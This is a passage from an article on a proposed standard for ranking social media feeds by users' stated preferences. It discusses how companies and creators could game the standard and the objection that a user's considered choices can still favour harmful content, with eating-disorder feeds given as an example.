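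Companies could also game the standard. The institute deliberately lets platforms design their own way of meeting it, so a company could choose the survey question that suits it best. It could rank videos by whether people say they would return for similar ones, the question that best predicted retention in Meta's research, and truthfully say that it was using stated preferences. Surveys of regret run by outsiders are harder to manipulate because the company doesn't write the questions, but creators can still inflate other indicators, for example by begging viewers to follow them.

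The hardest objection is about who decides what counts as value. The institute says it should be the user, on reflection. That standard leaves out harm to other people, and the Twitter study found that users who had time to think still chose posts attacking their political opponents. It can also conflict with what regulators want. Someone with an eating disorder may deliberately follow accounts about extreme dieting. Those follows could count as a long-term preference under the institute's indicators, but the Commission would probably see a feed full of such videos as a rabbit hole. A regret survey might eventually reveal the problem, but only after the person had watched the videos and regretted it.
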